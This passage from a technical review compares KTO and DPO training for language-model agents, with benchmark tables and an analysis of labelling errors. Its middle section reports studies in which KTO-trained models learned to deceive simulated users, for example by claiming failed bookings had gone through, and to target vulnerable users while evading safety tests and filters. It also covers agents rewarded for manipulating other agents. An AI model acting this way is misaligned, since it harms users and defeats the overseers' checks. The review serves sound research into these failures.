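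Lin and colleagues mainly compared their method with IRPO, a version of DPO for whole solutions that adds an imitation term. They gave KTO at most two good and two bad solutions per problem, to match the two pairs that the DPO-style methods received. The table shows the percentage of the 500 problems in MATH-500 that an 8-billion-parameter model solved after training with each method. The model solved 53.4% before this training.

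| Training | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | Pairs of solutions | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| KTO | Labels on solutions | 56.2 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Step-DPO | Pairs of steps | 56.8 | – | – |
| Step-KTO | Labels on solutions and steps | 59.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

On whole solutions, IRPO led KTO by 2.0 points after one round and trailed by 5.2 after three. With 500 problems, the margin of error is about 6 points, so neither gap is conclusive. After one round of training on two 70-billion-parameter models, KTO led by 1.2 points on one and tied on the other.

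IRPO's decline over the rounds may have more to do with its imitation term than with learning from pairs. When Xiong and colleagues added such a term to M-DPO, their best model came from the second round, and they suspect the term makes the model's output less varied. Without it, M-DPO improved in all three rounds. Plain DPO might therefore have kept up with KTO in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but they didn't include it.

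Step-KTO beat Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO by 2.6 points, or 13 problems. This is the only comparison in mathematics that gives both methods feedback on steps, but the methods differed in more than their loss. Step-DPO's pairs came from a separate process that used a larger model, and Step-KTO also had labels on whole solutions, which Step-DPO lacked. Lin and colleagues dropped any problem still unsolved after eight tries, and they ran Step-DPO for only one round. On a set of 40 competition problems, Step-DPO solved 11 and Step-KTO solved 9.

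Adding step labels to KTO gives a small but consistent gain. Step-KTO beat ordinary KTO on MATH-500 by 3.2, 4.2 and 2.6 points in the three rounds, and by 0.6 and 1.0 points on the two larger models. Each gap could be due to chance, but they all favor step labels, as did the comparisons of step and outcome labels in Werewolf and on websites.

Lin and colleagues also wanted the reasoning itself to improve, so they had another model look for errors in solutions that reached the right answer. After three rounds, it found errors in 21.1% of KTO's correct solutions and 19.9% of Step-KTO's, down from 27.3% at the start. About 63 of each method's correct solutions had errors, so Step-KTO's share was lower because it solved more problems. KTO achieved most of the improvement in reasoning without any labels on steps.

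### The comparisons side by side

The experiments with Chen and colleagues' web agents and with the search agents in *Bathys*, both described earlier, also belong in this list. Leads in the table are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Task | What each label covers | Same data for both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and reasoning (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | A single reply | Yes, each pair split in two | KTO level or ahead from 1B to 30B |
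| Mathematics with an interpreter (Xiong and colleagues) | A whole attempt | Same recipe, own attempts after round 1 | DPO ahead by 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Fixing bugs (Yu and colleagues) | A whole attempt | Same set of training tasks | KTO ahead in 12 of 16 comparisons, by at most 1.8 |
| Tool calling (Cui and colleagues) | A single answer | No score for DPO | No comparison possible |
| Reasoning with feedback (Yuan and colleagues) | The solution in each turn | Yes | KTO ahead by 4.3 at 7B; DPO failed at 70B |
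| Mathematics, whole solutions (Lin and colleagues) | A whole solution | Same recipe, own solutions after round 1 | At 8B, IRPO ahead by 2.0 after one round, KTO by 5.2 after three |
| Mathematics, steps (Lin and colleagues) | A step, plus the whole solution for KTO | No | KTO ahead by 2.6 after one round |
| Using websites (Chen and colleagues) | A step | Same attempts, but only DPO followed SFT | KTO ahead by 0.4 and 5.5 |
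| Searching the web (*Bathys*) | A whole search | Same pool, different selection | KTO ahead by 3.0 and 7.5 |

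## What goes wrong when the labels on actions are wrong or incomplete?

A wrong label makes KTO raise the probability of a bad action or lower that of a good one. DPO avoids some labelling errors by comparing two actions in the same state, but it is still affected by others. Neither method can correct for a judge who sees only part of what the agent did. In one study, models trained with KTO learned to win approval by misleading simulated users. In another, agents reached their goals more often without becoming any safer.

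### Four labelling errors in one small task

In the renaming attempt, copying the outcome label to each step marks the wrong click on notes.txt as good. Judging each step separately avoids that error, but other errors are still possible.

| Error | Example | Does a matched pair help? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the outcome to every step | The attempt succeeds, so the click on notes.txt gets a good label | Partly. Only the two compared actions enter the loss, but later events can still decide which one looks better |
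| Judging an action by a lucky result | The agent renames whichever file is selected without checking, and it happens to be report.txt | Only if the developer tries both actions several times |
| Missing harm that appears later | The agent closes notes.txt with "Save", which keeps a stray character it had typed, and nobody notices for a week | No. Closing without saving leads to the same screen |
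| Blaming a sound action for a lost state | Another program has locked report.txt, so every attempt fails, and opening the folder gets a bad label | Yes. Both actions fail, so they form no pair |

It takes many attempts to remove the effect of luck. Suppose clicking on the right file leads to success 90% of the time and clicking on notes.txt 80%. With copied outcome labels, the wrong click gets a good label 80% of the time. KTO can still lower its probability, but only if the weights require a higher share of good labels than that. If the developer instead returns to the open folder, tries each click once and keeps the pair when the outcomes differ, the share of pairs in which the wrong click looks better is

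0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

With ten tries of each click, the share is still about 21%. DPO would usually push in the right direction here, but the developer would need many pairs.

A judge who inspects the action itself doesn't depend on luck in this way. But bad actions are often rare, and then even a good judge's "bad" labels are unreliable. If one action in ten is bad and the judge is right 92% of the time, then out of 100 actions the judge correctly marks 9.2 as bad and wrongly marks another 7.2. About 44% of the "bad" labels fall on sound actions, and the developer has probably given these labels extra weight because they are rare. KTO's small gradient on hard examples offers little protection against wrong labels when actions are short.

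Building pairs from the same labels would not remove the labelling errors. But if the judge's mistakes are independent, nearly all the mistaken pairs contain two sound actions, so DPO makes one sound action more likely and the other less likely, while KTO only makes the mislabelled one less likely.

### Learning to win approval

Some labels record only whether a person liked an action. This is weak evidence that the action was good, because the person may not see everything the agent did, and what the agent says can change the person's mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such labels. They used repeated rounds of KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

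Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They applied each conversation's label to all the model's replies in it, trained with KTO, and collected new conversations from the updated model. In two of their four settings the model replied only once, so each label applied to a single action. In the other two, conversations had about two replies.

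The booking setting shows most clearly how approval and quality can differ. The user asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or talk them out of the trip.

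In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement, to leave out the risks when users asked about something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Matched pairs would probably not have prevented this. A user who can't see the tool's error would prefer "Your flight is booked" to "The booking failed", so DPO would train the model to tell the same lie. Williams and colleagues didn't test DPO, but they got similar results when they trained the model to imitate only the top-rated conversations, which supports their view that the feedback caused the problem, not KTO.

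The researchers then made most of the simulated users harder to exploit. In the setting where users discussed personal problems, only 2% would approve of harmful encouragement, and the model received notes that included hints about how easily each user could be influenced. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. A less obvious clue also worked. In a test where half the users were vulnerable, the only clue was that the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart even faster.

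This kind of targeting is hard to detect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for flattery and toxic language gave the same results as before training.

None of the remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked reliably:

- They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set. The harmful behaviour hardly changed, but the model scored better on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
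- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. But in the personal-problems and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.
- They used the removed conversations as bad examples for KTO. This did not clearly work better than discarding them.

Filtering also changed the kind of deception in the booking setting. The model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. This happened even though GPT-4o-mini had access to the tool's errors and instructions to look for attempts to hide them.

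Williams and colleagues simulated the users, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The study shows that a model trained with KTO can learn to exploit a flaw in its labels, but it doesn't measure how often real users' feedback has such flaws. Developers sometimes reward deception on purpose. In Ye and colleagues' Werewolf experiment, a werewolf's lies are labelled good if the players don't vote the werewolf out.

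### More arrivals but no more safety

*CONSCIENTIA*, published in April 2026, describes agents that have to resist deception. In a simplified New York, 150 "Blue" agents try to reach their destinations, while 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into going past billboards. The Blue agents don't know which agents are Blue and which are Red. All the agents start from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and both sides train with KTO between generations.

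The developers chose KTO because they judged whole journeys, and two journeys soon differ too much in their history and conversations to make a reliable pair for DPO.

| Generation | Reached the destination | Visited a billboard | Reached it without visiting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 76.0% | 26 of 150 |
| 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 36 of 150 |
| 10 | 57.3% | 76.0% | 27 of 150 |

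Generation 10 was the most successful, and generation 8 was the safest. In every generation, at least 70.7% of Blue agents visited a billboard, which *CONSCIENTIA* counts as being led astray. This share was higher than before training in seven of the nine trained generations, perhaps partly because the Red agents were learning too. Generation 10 had 17 more successful journeys than the untrained model, but 16 of those 17 passed a billboard.

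The rise in success is about as large as its margin of error, and generation 10 was the best of nine, so some of the rise may be luck. We also can't attribute it to KTO, because there was no SFT or DPO agent for comparison and a larger model generated additional training examples.

Those additional examples may help explain the result. The prompt for the Blue examples was for single moves and defined a good move as a reasonable step towards the destination, without mentioning billboards. Agents that learned from such labels should arrive more often but pass just as many billboards, as generation 10 did. The prompt for the Red examples defined a good recommendation as one that took the other agent past a billboard, so successful deception counted as good there too.

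Persuasion alone doesn't explain the high rate of billboard visits. Among 317 journeys in which a Blue agent never met a Red one, 49.5% still passed a billboard. The rate was 56.6% after one meeting and 94.8% after several, although agents that wander longer also have more chances to meet someone.

Labeling whole journeys works badly for this task. Blue agents immediately rejected more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to visit a billboard, but 84.6% of the agents that rejected one at first gave in to manipulation later. If a billboard visit gives every action in the journey a bad label, most of those correct refusals are labeled bad.

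Labels on single moves could avoid this, but only if the judge can recognise manipulation. The developers had three language models rate 200 journeys and measured how well the ratings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.648 on whether an agent was heading for its goal, but only 0.204 on whether it had resisted manipulation. The developers used these ratings only for analysis. If a developer used them as labels, what the agent learned about manipulation would depend heavily on which judge the developer picked.

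### Better judges and later reviews

A developer can give the judge information that the user lacks. In the booking example, a program could check whether the reservation exists. A later review could also catch harm that wasn't visible at first, such as the stray character in notes.txt.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, tested how much information to give a model that judges an agent's actions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning on the household game ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. The standard method gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Their method, SERL, adds a judge called the teacher, which is a recent copy of the agent that is shown what happened after each action. If the teacher assigns an action a higher probability than the agent did, SERL strengthens that action more after a success and weakens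 it less after a failure.

| What the teacher saw | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The environment's immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| The rest of the attempt | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| A successful attempt and the immediate response | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| A successful attempt, the rest of this one and the immediate response | 76.1% | 77.0% |

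The teacher was no more useful when it saw more of what happened after an action. The later parts of an attempt also reflect many other actions, so they are weaker evidence about any one of them. This result is evidence against judging every step by everything that followed. But the two games are a poor test of checking later for specific harm, because little harm in either game appears only after the attempt ends.

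The quality of the judge mattered a lot. In another test, an outside model acted as judge by summarising what had gone right or wrong in the attempt, and the teacher saw the summary. The agent succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.1% of WebShop tasks with Kimi-K2.6 as the judge, but on 76.4% and 69.2% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the smaller judge couldn't fit the long WebShop histories into its context.

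In SERL, the final reward determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the teacher mainly affects by how much, which limits the damage a mistaken teacher can do. KTO lacks this safeguard, so a weak judge could do more harm in KTO than these results suggest.

### Should every step get a label?

A developer might do better to leave out steps with unreliable labels. Li, Lyu and colleagues got mixed results when they compared feedback on every step with feedback merged across steps in similar situations. On WebShop, feedback on every step gave higher success for all three sources they used alone, but merged feedback gave higher success for all six combinations. The differences were at most 3.4 points.

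Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, compared several ways of choosing steps. Their agents train other language models, a task with many decisions about data, settings and testing. They collected 350 successful runs and had GLM-5.3, the model they went on to train, judge each decision three times. The criteria were whether the analysis behind the decision was sound, the choice fitted the circumstances and the agent carried it out properly. Even in these successful runs, 7.58% of the decisions were problematic.

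They then used SFT on different parts of the runs. The agent could still read the omitted parts as context but did not learn to imitate them. The agent trained models, and the score combines those models' results on six tasks.

| Text the agent learned to imitate | Share of text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 36.56 |
| Everything | 100% | 45.61 |
| Everything except steps with tool failures | 89% | 45.12 |
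| The steps most important to the result | 77% | 43.21 |
| Well-judged decisions | 75% | 48.24 |

Using only the important steps did worse than using all of them, probably because an important step can still be a mistake. Leaving out tool failures didn't help either. A failed call may have been reasonable to try, and a poor plan may still produce calls that work.

Training on only the well-judged decisions produced better results than training on all decisions in each of the six tasks, but the overall lead of 2.63 points is uncertain. When Zheng and colleagues ran the untrained agent three times, its score on the writing task ranged from 25.79 to 52.57. That variation alone would move the combined score by 2.6 points.

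The labels look fairly good. Human reviewers accepted 97.5% of a sample of 400 quality judgements, though they saw the model's reasons before deciding, which makes agreement easier. *RSI-Prime* used SFT, so it didn't train on the problematic decisions. KTO could have used them as bad examples, but Zheng and colleagues didn't try that.

For DPO, a developer can be even more selective and keep only steps where a different action led to success. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with an agent's failed attempts at research questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives at each step and scores them along with the original action. Where the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent continues from the alternative on its own. If it succeeds, the two actions become a pair.

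This method needs pairs at only 16% of steps. On 103 questions, it raised accuracy from about 36% to 49.5%, at least 5 points more than any other training method tested. One of those methods was DPO on every step, with the same judge but without the check on outcomes, so the gain may come from more accurate labels rather than from using fewer of them.

A single success is also weak evidence that the alternative was better. Suppose the agent would succeed 30% of the time from that step whichever action it took. If it continues from five alternatives, there is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed. The judge's scores should screen out many of these false improvements, but running the original action again would test this more directly.

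*VH-GPO* (2026) pairs the actions at the first point where a failed attempt differs from a successful one that a teacher model helped to complete. This gives a matched pair without a judge's score, but the first difference isn't always the mistake. If the agent and the teacher open the same folder in two equally good ways, and the agent then clicks on the wrong file, training on the pair changes how the agent opens folders but doesn't correct the wrong click.
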